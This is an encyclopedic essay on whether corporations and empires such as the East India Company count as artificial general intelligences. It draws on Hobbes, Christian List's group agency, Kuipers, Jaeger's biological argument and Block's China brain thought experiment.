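# Whether an empire or a corporation could be an artificial general intelligence

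## The question and its terms

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system made by people that can achieve goals or solve problems across a wide range of tasks and environments, at about the human level or above. Most people who use the term are thinking of a computer program. But people also make corporations and states, which also seem to pursue goals, gather information and do work that no single person could. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore hold that these organisations are already artificial agents, whose hardware is people, offices and records instead of silicon chips.

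Many people who doubt that a computer could act, think or feel point out that it has no living cells and no body to keep alive. An empire contains living people, but it is not itself an organism either. Anyone who excludes computers for this reason has to exclude empires too, or explain the difference.

### Hobbes's artificial man

The comparison is much older than computers. Thomas Hobbes made it at the start of *Leviathan* (1651), his treatise on the state. He argued that since life is "but a motion of Limbs" that begins in some principal part within, automata, "Engines that move themselves by springs and wheeles", could be said to have an artificial life. He called the heart a spring, the nerves strings and the joints wheels. Human art, he wrote, goes further and imitates man himself. It creates the commonwealth or state, which is "but an Artificiall Man", larger and stronger than the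 natural man it exists to protect.

Hobbes compared the parts of the state to those of a human being. Sovereignty is the artificial soul, which gives motion to the whole body. Magistrates and officers are the joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves, because they move each member to do its duty. Counsellors serve as the memory, and equity and laws as "an artificiall Reason and Will". Sedition is sickness, and civil war is death. Hobbes stated explicitly that man is both the material of the state and its maker.

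This is an analogy. Hobbes set no test for whether a state reasons, and a reader can accept the whole passage and still believe that only the sovereign and the subjects reason. But two of its assumptions have lasted. One is that a thing can be artificial even if its parts are living people. The other is that life lies in how a thing moves, whatever its parts are. Writers who reserve agency for living things reject the second.

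### Four questions, and a fifth

To ask whether an empire could be an AGI is to ask four things at once:

1. Is an empire one thing that acts, or only a great many people acting?
2. Is it generally intelligent?
3. Is it artificial?
4. Does its material matter to any of these?

A thing can be artificial, generally intelligent or a single agent without being all three. A chess computer is artificial and, on some definitions, acts, but its skill covers only one game. An adult human being acts and has general intelligence, but is not an artefact. The pedestrians on a busy street have plenty of general intelligence between them, but they are not a single agent. So showing that the British Empire commanded an enormous range of skills does not show that those skills belonged to a single agent.

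A fifth question is whether an empire has experiences. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, point out that some influential definitions of AGI are based on what a system can accomplish, which removes consciousness from the criteria. A system could meet such a definition without feeling anything. Real intelligence or agency may still require experience, but that is a substantive claim, and including it in the definition would assume it without argument.

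### Agents and intelligence

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List counts something as an agent if it meets three conditions. It must have representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. It must also be able to interact with its surroundings on the basis of these states. In his example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants to drink some, and goes to the kitchen to get it. The conditions do not specify what an agent is made of, and they do not require emotions or a capacity for moral reasoning.

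Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent more broadly in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, as anything that an observer can view as "perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that environment through actuators" (quoted in Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*, 2026). Actuators are the parts that act on the surroundings, such as wheels or muscles. A thermostat meets this definition because it senses the temperature and switches the boiler on. An empire meets it almost as easily, because its frontier posts send in reports and its armies carry out orders. The harder dispute is therefore about List's conditions, and whether the beliefs and goals belong to the empire or only to the people in it.

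A group agent is an organised collective that is itself an agent. List's examples include firms, courts, universities, churches and states. He excludes pedestrians on a street, and also workers on strike, who cooperate and may share intentions but remain, on his account, separate agents. A group can be an agent even if its members quarrel.

General intelligence is the ability to reach goals or solve problems across a wide range of tasks and environments, however a system produces it. A person who can cook, keep accounts and find the way around a strange city has it, unlike a program that only plays chess. People agree on this rough idea but not on a more precise definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the disagreement to conflicting values, because calling behaviour intelligent partly means calling it good or useful, and people differ about what is worth doing well. List suggests that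 intelligence may be a cluster of separate capacities, such as mathematical, verbal and musical ones, in which case a system could far exceed humans in some and fall far short of them in others.

It is unclear whether organisations count as "artificial". Schwitzgebel defines an AI as something both artificial and intelligent, and treats both terms as having vague boundaries. He avoids "machine" because in one sense the human body is a machine, and "computer" because the word first meant a person who did arithmetic. For him, robots that engineers build from frog cells plausibly count as artificial, but babies conceived by in vitro fertilisation do not. This definition is broad enough to leave room for organisations, but he also wants it to exclude whatever we ordinarily regard as non-artificial, and ordinary usage does not settle whether empires are artificial. Corporations seem the simpler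 case, since many are created by a founding document on a known date. Empires often grow through wars and accidents that nobody planned as a whole. Still, Schwitzgebel imagines future AI systems that look more grown and trained than programmed, so the lack of a blueprint is not enough to rule an empire out.

### Material and mind

A substrate is the material and parts that carry out a process. The same long division can run in a schoolchild's neurons, on a silicon chip, or in a row of clerks passing slips of paper.

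Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, rather than by what it is made of. For a functionalist, the belief that it is raining is whatever state rain normally causes and that leads someone who wants to stay dry to pick up an umbrella. Multiple realisability is the claim that the same kind of state or capacity can exist in different substrates, as a pendulum and a quartz crystal can both keep time. List applies this claim to agency, which he says can have at least three kinds of hardware: biological in people and animals, electronic in robots, and social in group agents.

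Neither doctrine implies that every substrate can realise a mind. A functionalist could hold that a mind's operations are too fast and too finely connected for clerks exchanging letters to perform. That objection concerns performance, and faster, better-connected clerks might overcome it. A substrate boundary is the stronger claim that only some substrates can realise an agent, an intelligence or a conscious mind. Anyone who asserts such a boundary has to specify which of the three it applies to. For instance, the claim that only living tissue can feel pain restricts which substrates can be conscious, but leaves open whether a robot can pursue a goal.

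A system is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that system. Schwitzgebel thinks examples define the term better than any formula. The sting of a pinch on the back of the hand is conscious, but a person's knowledge that pomegranates are red is not conscious while they are thinking about something else. List sharply distinguishes consciousness from agency. He treats corporations and the more autonomous AI systems as agents, but calls the prospect of a conscious AI very hypothetical.

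### The East India Company

General claims about organisations are easier to assess with an example. The English East India Company is a good one because it was both a corporation and the ruler of an empire.

A royal charter created the East India Company in 1600. According to Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, this and later charters let the Company make laws and punish offenders, provided that its laws did not contradict England's. It could also raise its own military forces from 1661 and mint money from 1677. For the first half of the eighteenth century, according to H. V. Bowen, in *The Business of Empire*, it was mostly a steady trading business with a few coastal enclaves in India. Then its forces under Robert Clive won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenues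 of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The money paid for a larger army, which took more territory. By 1800, Srivastava writes, the Company had a bigger military force than England's. According to an 1833 calculation that Bowen cites, it had 500,000 square miles of India and 93.7 million subjects, who paid £22.7 million a year in tax.

Edmund Burke called the East India Company "a state in the disguise of a merchant". Historians disagree about when this became true. Bowen dates the change to the decades after 1756, but *The Company-State*, a history of the Company's early institutions, argues that the Company was a polity and a corporate sovereign well before its conquests. The Company stopped trading in 1833, handed the administration of India to the British government in 1858 and ceased to exist in 1874.

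Twenty-four directors, elected each year by the shareholders, ran all this from East India House in London. Below them were committees and clerks. One of the clerks was the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who joined at seventeen, stayed for thirty-five years and drafted some 1,700 despatches to India. *Mill on India* (Moir, 1990) reproduces a colleague's account of how a despatch was written. A letter arrived from India with a bundle of papers. A department made an abstract and sent copies to the Chairman, the Deputy Chairman and the responsible committee. An official took instructions from the two chairmen, unless the matter was routine, and prepared a draft. Once the chairmen had initialled it, the draft went to the President of the Board of Control, the government body that had supervised the Company since 1784. The President could alter the draft, and the committee could then alter it again.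 Next, the full Court of Directors discussed it, and any director who disagreed could record a dissent. The Board examined the result once more, and at least thirteen directors signed the fair copy.

Mill said that in this procedure he was "merely one wheel in a machine". A despatch could express a policy that nobody who handled it had chosen in quite that form, which is some reason to credit the decision to the Company rather than to any of them. But at every stage a person read the papers, formed a judgement and wrote something down, so both sides in the dispute over group agents can cite the example.

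It is also unclear whether the Company was a single agent. In the 1770s a letter from London and its answer took ten months, long enough for officials in India to start a major war and make peace. Bowen reports that London always opposed further conquest, yet governors-general kept annexing territory. Mill told a parliamentary committee in 1852 that the home authorities could set aside very few acts of the Indian government, and did most good by criticising them to guide later decisions. One could describe the Company as a single agent with poor control over its parts, or as several agents that shared a name and a treasury. The Company was also only part of the British Empire, though one estimate of 1815 put 65 per cent of the empire's people in its territories.

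### The main positions

Realists about group agency hold that some organisations are agents in their own right. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, names List and Peter French among them. French argued in 1979 that a corporation's organisation chart and decision rules turn individuals' intentions into a corporate decision. List adds that group agents are a special case of AI.

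Individualists reply that only the members act. Manuel Velasquez, whom Fourie presents as the strongest critic of French's view, holds that every corporate action originates in people and that a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense.

Some writers hold that an agent must be made of living material, so a computer cannot be one however well it performs. Enactivists, for example, ground agency in the way living things are organised. They hold that an agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings, answer to norms set by its own survival, and actively regulate its exchanges with the world. Other writers, including Anil Seth, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Ned Block, stress the role of biology in consciousness rather than agency.

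According to the parity argument, an objection based on what a system is made of applies to empires and corporations just as it does to computers, so consistency requires excluding all of them or none. The argument does not determine which.

A defender of the boundary can answer that an empire differs from a computer because the empire's agency derives entirely from the living agents who are its members, and a computer has no such members.

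People also disagree about whether general intelligence requires consciousness. Velasquez ties genuine intention to a conscious mind, which would exclude any empire that has no experiences of its own. Those who define general intelligence by outcomes can accept that an empire feels nothing and still ask how much it can do.

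## The view that corporations and states are already artificial agents

List argues that firms and states have goals of their own and are a special case of artificial intelligence. He uses the example of a newspaper reporting that Microsoft intends to increase its profits. A reader can take the sentence as shorthand for what the managers, directors or shareholders intend, but List thinks this reading is wrong for some organisations.

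### Why List thinks some groups are agents

List's argument has two premises. The first is that social scientists cannot make sense of what certain organised groups do unless they treat those groups as agents with beliefs and goals. As evidence, he cites how economists and political scientists work. Economists model a firm as a single rational actor, and List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit their picture of the self-interested maximiser better than any human being does. Scholars of international relations treat states the same way, for instance when they model the Cold War as a two-player game between the United States and the Soviet Union.

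The second premise is that if we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has that property. List takes this from a more general view that we should decide what exists by consulting the best scientific theories and accepting whatever their explanations require. We believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields on these grounds. Together the premises give us a provisional reason to believe that the groups in question are agents. It is provisional because the theories may change, or someone may find a special reason to doubt them.

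The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to deny one of them. The first is easier to challenge, because it requires more than the convenience of treating a firm as an agent. Astronomers treat planets as points when they calculate orbits, even though planets have size. An economist could likewise regard the single profit-maximising firm as a simplification of what thousands of employees do. List needs cases in which even a complete account of the individuals would leave something out. He finds some support in formal results about how groups combine their members' judgements, which show that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds.

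List also borrows a case from the philosopher Philip Pettit. In 1987 the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy throughout and had terrible safety procedures, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. The failure seems to have lain more in how the company worked than in any individual, but that does not make the company an agent. List points out that we do not blame a hurricane, even though it can do enormous damage for which nobody is responsible.

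An empire may be several agents rather than one. The East India Company's directors disliked conquest, but a historian who attributed that dislike to the whole Company would have predicted its behaviour badly. Treating London and Bengal as two agents with different aims would have worked better. On List's account, a group can be an agent even if its members quarrel, as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does overall. A well-run firm may easily meet that condition, but a large empire might fail it even though several of its parts meet it.

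In *From Trust to Corporate Agency*, Tallant and Pouryousefi give another argument for realism, based on trust. Philosophical theories of trust generally require that whoever we trust is a moral agent, and people talk, behave and theorise as if they trust corporations. Tallant and Pouryousefi take this to support the view that corporations are moral agents, which emerge from individuals, rules and a complex internal organisation. A sceptic can reply that people may be wrong about what they can trust. The argument also gives less support to the view that empires are agents, because many of their subjects never trusted them.

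### Software that runs on people

Group agency alone would not make a corporation an AI. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that AI should be defined by a system's capacities for thought and action, not by the technology that produces them. He points out that for much of the twentieth century most AI programs processed explicit symbols with tools from logic, whereas today's neural networks pick up statistical patterns from data, yet we call both AI. On this definition, the lack of a computer is no reason to deny that an organisation is an AI.

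The remaining step is to show that a group of people can run something like a program. Here List draws on the logician and computer scientist Rohit Parikh, who proposed in *Social software* (2002) that researchers construct and verify social procedures as systematically as computer scientists do with programs. One of his examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Approaches to Social Procedures*, is a method for dividing a cake among three or more people. One person cuts a piece for herself and the others inspect it. Anyone who thinks it too big may trim it, return the trimmings to the rest of the cake and ask for the smaller piece. When nobody objects any longer, the last person to ask for the piece takes it and leaves. The others repeat the procedure with the remaining cake until only two people are left, and then one cuts and the other chooses.

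The trimming is a loop, as in a computer program, and Parikh proves the method fair much as a computer scientist would prove a program correct. He looks for a statement that is true at the start and stays true however often the loop runs. Here the statement is that the main part of the cake is big enough for the people still waiting. It is true at the start, when the main part is the whole cake. Trimming a piece only adds to the main part, so it cannot make the statement false. If the statement is also still true after each round, down to the last person, then everyone can get what they consider at least an equal share.

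The East India Company's despatches went through a similar loop, as one office after another altered the draft. So organisations run procedures that we can analyse as computations, but a computation need not be an agent. The cake-cutting procedure, for example, has no goals, although the people following it do. As List acknowledges, Parikh applied his term to voting systems and institutions in general and did not focus on group agency. Parikh's work therefore supports the claim that people can serve as hardware, but the claim that what they run is sometimes an agent still depends on List's argument from explanation.

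List leaves some further parallels for others to investigate. Corporations and AI systems both combine inputs from many sources, have to revise their beliefs as new information arrives, and work badly if their beliefs and goals do not fit together. He also expects the lines between biological, electronic and social hardware to blur as engineers build robots from living tissue and organisations hand more of their work to machines.

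Kendy Hess, a philosopher at the College of the Holy Cross and a former corporate lawyer, presented organizational structure as AI technology in a July 2025 keynote called "Humans in the Noose: Organizational Structure as AI Technology". She gave it at *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a workshop in Oxford run by the university's Institute for Ethics in AI. The title seems to play on "human in the loop", the usual phrase for a person who supervises an automated system. Hess has long defended corporate agents against the charge that they are ghostly or imaginary. On her account, a corporate agent is a material thing with people in it, and what the members do under its coordinating structures is what the corporation does. This comes close to calling the structure a technology that runs on the members. She does not seem to have published the talk. The recent work listed on her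 department's PhilPeople page includes a 2025 article by her on corporate agency, but nothing by her on AI.

### Passing for an agent and being one

To strengthen the parallel, List compares two tests. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that instead of asking whether machines can think, we should ask whether a computer could do well in an imitation game, where it must give written answers that an observer cannot tell from a human's. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for agency based on the "intentional stance", which means predicting something's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals. Dennett calls anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way an intentional system. A volcano does not qualify, because we predict it better by taking the "physical stance" and applying the laws of nature.

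According to List, something that passes Dennett's test, meaning that we can successfully interpret it as an agent, will probably also do well in a suitable imitation game, and vice versa. The game does not have to be a conversation. He suggests one in which self-driving cars would have to pass for cars with human drivers in heavy traffic. Theorists of group agency have argued that firms and other organisations pass Dennett's test.

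Conversation is a poor test for organisations. Turing's game is informative because no human writes the machine's answers, but a human nearly always writes an organisation's letters, so naturally they sound human. How an organisation behaves over years, as its staff come and go, is better evidence about the organisation itself.

For Turing and Dennett, what makes something an agent is that it can be successfully interpreted as one. List holds instead that a thing is an agent only if it really meets his three conditions. Successfully interpreting it as an agent is good evidence that it meets them, much as a high thermometer reading is good evidence of a fever but not the fever itself. In his 2025 paper, he adds that many people will think Dennett's approach makes agency depend too much on the observer.

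List's claim about organisations is stronger than that of Dennett's followers, and easier to attack. For Dennett's followers, an empire is an agent if its moves can be predicted from its supposed aims. List also requires the empire to have something that functions as a belief and something that functions as a goal. In the East India Company, the abstracts of incoming letters might function as beliefs and the standing instructions to governors as goals. A critic can object that these documents are only marks on paper until a clerk reads them.

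List quotes Dennett's remark that a human being is made of some hundred trillion cells, each a "mindless mechanism". If a person made of such parts can choose freely, then the fact that an AI system is mechanical does not by itself show that it cannot. The same reasoning should answer the objection that a corporation is only a mechanism. But a corporation is made up of people, who have minds, and a critic can argue that it has no mind beyond theirs.

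### Kuipers on corporations

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012) that people who worry about robots taking over have overlooked the artificial agents they already live with. Corporations have goals, make plans and use their resources to carry them out, and Kuipers concludes that they meet Russell and Norvig's textbook definition of an agent.

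A thermostat also meets that definition, but he further requires an intelligent agent to represent knowledge and draw inferences from it. A corporation keeps some of its knowledge in databases, reports and memos, but most of it is in the minds and skills of its members, including their sense of how things are done there. It draws some inferences through fixed business processes. Others start with one person's decision, which the appropriate colleagues check against the corporation's goals and values before anyone acts on it.

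Kuipers thinks that corporations vary in how independent they are of particular people. He considers a tiny company to be in effect the same agent as its founders, but a large one to be a separate agent. His evidence is that Apple was able to fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which he says could not have happened if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent.

Jobs's firing shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but not that it was anything more than its other senior managers. Kuipers anticipates this objection, granting that the firing resulted from a political struggle among managers but saying that such a struggle can also be how a corporation decides. In a brain, some neurons excite and others inhibit until one signal wins, and we still say that the person made the decision. Kuipers is right that both descriptions of the firing can be true. But we have independent reasons to believe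 there is a person over and above the neurons, while the existence of a corporate agent over and above the managers is the point in dispute.

Kuipers extends the argument beyond business. For-profit corporations belong to a larger "genus" that includes charities, unions, churches and governments. These are all legal constructs made up of other intelligent agents. They can own property, make contracts, sue, be punished for crimes, and outlive all their members. They also compete, and Kuipers thinks this Darwinian selection leads naturally to a drive to survive, which a robot may or may not have. The East India Company fits this description closely. The British Empire as a whole fits it much less well, because it had no charter and nobody could sue it under that name, though the governments within it qualify.

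Kuipers insists that a corporation is not a person and is unlikely to be conscious in any meaningful sense. It has no conscience because it cannot feel shame or guilt. It also has no imagination, which he defines as the ability to envision a state of affairs that does not yet exist. Apple, for example, depended on Jobs to picture the products he wanted.

His claim that corporations lack imagination is hard to reconcile with the rest of his paper. Having a goal means representing things as they should be but are not yet, so an agent with no imagination at all, in his sense, would have no goals. He probably has in mind something richer, such as the ability to invent a new product. Even then, he credits a corporation with its members' knowledge without explaining why their imagination should be treated differently. If members' abilities count as the corporation's, Apple was imaginative while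 Jobs worked there. He could avoid that conclusion by not counting members' abilities, but then Apple would not have had most of the knowledge he would credit to it.

### Is an empire artificial?

A group that is clearly an agent must still be artificial to count as an AI. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI described group agency in its workshop announcement as "a sort of artificial agency", because we create and shape corporations. Lawyers have said similar things for much longer. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on whether the law should recognise AI systems as persons, sets out the two main legal traditions. In one, the state creates the corporation, which is an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". In the other, corporations gain some independent reality and develop interests of their own.

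The view that a corporation is an artificial agent combines ideas from both traditions. It takes the idea that a corporation is artificial from the first, in which corporations hardly exist outside the law, and the idea that it is real enough to act from the second, which places less emphasis on anyone having made it. The two ideas are compatible because people can make something that then acts independently, as parents and programmers do.

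*From Slaves to Synths?* also contrasts corporations with AI systems. Corporations are groups of people, and we can ultimately trace their decisions to human beings, whereas AI systems are artefacts whose actions may be opaque even to their makers. The contrast is less sharp than it looks. The inquiry into the capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* traced many individual acts and omissions but found no one who had decided to run an unsafe ferry company.

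Empires are harder to classify than corporations because nobody planned them as a whole, but the difference is smaller than it seems. The merchants who founded the East India Company did not plan to govern Bengal, so most of what the Company became was also unplanned. And people deliberately designed much of the British Empire, including its laws, offices, taxes and courts.

Some AI systems may have no designer either. List notes that evolutionary computing, in which programs vary and compete in an artificial environment, might produce programs that no human designed. But somebody sets up that environment, whereas nobody set up the conditions in which empires compete. In that respect an empire is more like a footpath worn across a field by people who didn't set out to make one.

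Schwitzgebel's definition of AI does not settle whether an empire could count as one. He wants it to cover standard examples such as the early chatbot ELIZA, the chess computer Deep Blue, ChatGPT, delivery robots and quantum computers. None of these is an organisation, and an empire does not much resemble any of them. But he also allows for stranger systems, such as computers that use DNA and cyborgs that combine natural and artificial parts. An empire could be a combination of that kind, with people as the natural parts and offices as the artificial ones.

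The word "intelligent" is just as loose. Schwitzgebel observes that a liberal reading counts even a flywheel as intelligent, while a strict one excludes the classic AI programs of the 1960s to 1980s. In practice, he says, we classify systems by their similarity to the standard examples and by "some mushy general principles". An empire is not much like the standard examples, but it may fit the principles well. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) notes that several writers have called corporations AIs, but it classes corporations as "hybrid agents" because they are human organisations.

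If empires are not artificial, then no empire is an AGI, but only because of how empires came about. An empire could still be a generally intelligent agent that nobody built. People who deny that computers can be agents because they are not alive are objecting to what computers are made of. Whether that objection also applies to an empire does not depend on whether anyone planned it.

### The comparison in reverse

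Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), a group of social and computer scientists, accept much of the likeness between organisations and AI. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they compare the models behind chatbots to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy, but they think it is a mistake to regard any of these primarily as an intelligent agent.

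Farrell and colleagues argue that markets, states and large models all compress information. A price sums up a vast number of facts about who makes a product and who wants it, and buyers can act on the price without knowing any of them. Government statistics do the same for a population. These summaries leave out a lot. Before 2008, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables, paid little attention to housing, and missed the instability building up there. A large model likewise produces a useful but imperfect summary of the text that people have written, and can rearrange it on request. Farrell and colleagues suggest that we see these systems as agents because large systems are hard to think about and stories about characters are easy. They write that chatbots are "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit", and that we treat markets and states as agents in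 much the same way.

List and his opponents can agree that a bureaucracy and an AI model are alike and still disagree about whether either is an agent. The likeness supports treating the two in the same way, but we need a test of agency to decide whether both are agents or neither is. Farrell and colleagues set a high standard. They say that intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models in light of evidence, and design new goals. List's conditions don't require an agent to invent its goals, so a firm that pursued the same aim for a century could be an agent throughout.

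Their comparison also fits some institutions better than others. A market has no headquarters and adopts no policy, and List's argument gives no reason to think it is an agent. The East India Company had a headquarters, and after 1765 it changed from a trading business into one that relied largely on taxes, which looks like adopting a new goal in response to new circumstances. Farrell and colleagues could reply that the directors and governors changed their minds and the Company only recorded and transmitted their decisions.

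Their case against AI agency is weaker than it was in March 2025. They accepted that an artificial system could one day have the capacities of an agent, but judged that all existing systems were very far from it. Developers now routinely use large models to run agents that work through long tasks with little supervision, so describing the models as summaries of human text leaves out more of what they do.

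Others reject AI agency on grounds that would not necessarily rule out corporations. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model is not the kind of agent that can bear moral responsibility, because it does not own its outputs as commitments and is not guided by reasons. Keshet also argues that its outputs have only derived meaning, as a road sign does. A corporation does seem to make commitments, since it signs contracts that still bind it after everyone who negotiated them has left. It is less clear whether the corporation means anything by them or only its officers do. But if agency requires commitments, someone could count corporations as agents and exclude language models without referring to what either is made of.

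## The case that agency or mind requires living material

Several philosophers and scientists think that comparisons between minds, computers and organisations leave out something that only living things have. Some say that nothing can act or have general intelligence without it. Others say only that nothing can be conscious without it, and some of these accept that an unconscious machine could reason. If the second group is right, an empire may still be an agent without being conscious.

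### Organisms that set their own goals

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Johannes Jaeger (2023) argues that only living things can have agency, and therefore general intelligence. His definition of general intelligence has seven parts. Programmers can at least partly formalise three of them: reasoning, problem solving and learning. Jaeger thinks no program can do the other four, which are to have common sense, set its own goals, cope with ambiguity, and find new ways to represent what it knows. He considers the inability to set goals especially damaging.

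He traces goals to the way a living thing makes itself. A cell's metabolism produces proteins, fats and nucleic acids. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the chemical conditions inside the cell are right. The cell maintains those conditions with a membrane and transport proteins that let nutrients in and waste out, and it must also make both. So each process depends on the others, and they all stop if the cell runs out of energy. This continual production of a system's own parts and boundary is called autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making.

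According to Jaeger, a system like this already has the goal of keeping itself going, which nobody gave it. A bacterium that swims towards food is acting on its own behalf, even though it has no thoughts or intentions. A program's goals, by contrast, come from the people who write its instructions, choose its data and decide what counts as success. A program also does no work to keep existing. Someone can save it, erase it and load it again years later, and it will run as before.

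Jaeger adds that cells, unlike computers, do not keep software and hardware apart. Genes carry the instructions for the molecules that read them, so a cell's "software" builds the "hardware" that runs it. Programs can simulate self-production, but a simulated cell does not build the computer it runs on. He also contrasts the "small world" of a program, in which people have already defined every variable, with the "large world" of an organism. The organism has scarce and often misleading information, and first has to work out what its problem is.

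Jaeger says that living and non-living things differ in organisation rather than composition, since organisms contain the same chemical elements as everything else. On his view, anything with the right organisation would be an agent. He predicts that if anyone ever creates an AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

It isn't clear why a goal must originate inside a system to be that system's own. A conscript may come to want victory in a war that the government chose. Even the bacterium's goal came from outside in a sense, because natural selection removed the bacteria that did not pursue food. Jaeger could reply that selection, unlike a programmer, has no purpose to impose, and that the bacterium sustains its goal by living. But then whether a goal is a system's own depends on how the system sustains it, and a machine might come to sustain goals that a programmer gave it.

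Jaeger's conclusion about AGI also depends on his definition. List requires agents to have goals but not to have chosen them, and if AGI is defined by performance, a system that never set a goal could still be one. In 2023, Jaeger saw very little progress on common sense and ambiguity. Language models now often complete long, vaguely described tasks, so his argument depends more on the claim about goals than it did then.

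### Searle's causal powers

John Searle's argument concerns understanding and consciousness. In 1980 he attacked what he called strong AI, the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" (quoted in Hildt 2019, *Artificial Intelligence*). He argued that a program only says how to manipulate symbols, which is not enough to understand them. In his view, brains produce minds through their causal powers, meaning what their biochemistry does, much as stomachs digest food through theirs. He held that a machine with equivalent powers could think, but that running a program would not by itself give it those powers.

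Schwitzgebel notes that Searle explicitly limited his doubts about machine minds to standard twentieth-century computer architectures. Searle did not claim that only brains could have minds. But nobody knows which of the brain's powers matter for having a mind, so we can't yet check whether a chip or an empire has them.

### The nation of China

Ned Block had already used a thought experiment about an entire nation to argue against functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do. *The China Brain* (Block, 1978), an extract from his paper *Troubles with Functionalism*, builds up the thought experiment in two stages.

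He first imagines a body that looks human from the outside but has a hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs run to a bank of lights inside the head, and a set of buttons controls the nerves that move the body. A group of little men watches the lights. A letter on a wall card stands for the current state of the whole system. Each man has one very simple job. For instance, when the card shows a G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to an M.

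Together, the men's jobs make up a machine table, which lists an output and a next state for every combination of input and current state. Suppose this table also describes a real person. Then the body with the little men has the same functional organisation as that person, although none of the men needs to understand what the whole is doing.

In the second stage, Block replaces the little men with the population of China, which he puts at a billion. The Chinese government agrees to realise a human mind for an hour. Everyone receives a two-way radio that connects them to the right other people and to the artificial body. Satellites visible from anywhere in the country display the letters that used to be on the card. The population now does what a brain would do. Block sees nothing absurd in controlling a body by radio, and imagines a future in which businesses take out people's brains for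 cleaning and use radio to keep them connected to their bodies.

For that hour the system could be functionally equivalent to a person. If functionalism is true, the system would then have a person's mental states, including experiences. When someone stepped on the artificial foot, the system would feel a pain that none of the billion people with radios felt. Block finds this very hard to believe. He objects that functionalism is too liberal because it attributes minds to things that have none.

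A functionalist can reply that brains seem just as unlikely to have experiences. Block raises this objection himself, asking whether "a hunk of quivering gray stuff" is intuitively any better suited to having experiences than a crowd of little men. He answers that we know brains can have experiences, even though we can't explain how, because we know we have both brains and experiences. We have no such knowledge about nations. He adds that the nation's cries of pain are weaker evidence than ours because someone designed the nation to mimic a person.

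This answer puts the burden of proof on functionalists but does not refute them. By Block's own rule, we should reject a doctrine with an absurd consequence if we have no good reason to believe the doctrine, no independent reason to believe the consequence, and no way to explain the absurdity away. So someone who finds the general case for functionalism strong can accept that the nation would be in pain.

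Paul and Patricia Churchland tried to explain the absurdity away. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports their objection that a system as complex as a human mind would need at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 little men. The figure is so large because a machine table needs a separate entry for every combination of inputs, and a hundred million input lines, each either on or off, have about that many combinations. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so our intuitions about a billion people with radios would not apply to it.

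Sayan replies that the Churchlands were wrong to give every possible combination of inputs its own little man, and that a different arrangement could simulate a mind with far fewer. We know this is possible because the brain has no separate cell for each combination. If each person stood in for one neuron, the simulation would need roughly 86 billion people. We can still imagine that, though it is many more than Block allowed, and most people would probably find it just as hard to believe that the simulation felt pain.

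In this example, China's people all spend the hour imitating one brain, so China has no policy, governs nobody and isn't behaving as a state. Because a real empire is not functionally equivalent to a human being, functionalism does not imply that it has human experiences. Block's doubt is also specifically about experience, so someone could share it and still think that China, on an ordinary day, is an agent with goals.

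Block's example of a nation gives little support to the idea that a mind depends on living material. Every operator in the nation is a living person with a working brain, yet we still doubt that the whole has a mind. If the doubt is right, living material is not enough, and the nation's lack of a mind must have something to do with how its parts work together.

### Roles and mechanisms

Block has since suggested that the nation might lack the right kind of mechanism for consciousness. *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) distinguishes a role from its realiser, a distinction he also explained to the physicist Sean Carroll in a January 2026 interview. The role is the abstract organisation of a system, or what causes what, and the realiser is the mechanism that carries it out. For example, electronic circuits, relays and switches, or gears and pulleys can all multiply two numbers, so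 multiplication doesn't depend on which mechanism is used. Whether a system is conscious, however, may depend on its mechanism.

Block contrasts reasoning with freezing. A machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is, at least arguably, reasoning, but a machine can carry out the computations that describe freezing without producing ice. Block thinks we do not know whether consciousness is more like reasoning or freezing. His boundary therefore applies to consciousness, and he leaves room for a machine that reasons without feeling anything. An empire might also reason without feeling anything.

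In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) tentatively suggests that the crucial mechanism is the way nervous systems turn chemical signals into electrical ones and back again. He mentions comb jellies, simple sea animals that at one stage seem to have had a purely electrical nervous system and that never gave rise to more complex animals. But he notes that chemical connections between cells are easier to modify through experience. This would explain why evolution favoured them, but it does not yet explain why switching between chemical and electrical signals should produce any feeling.

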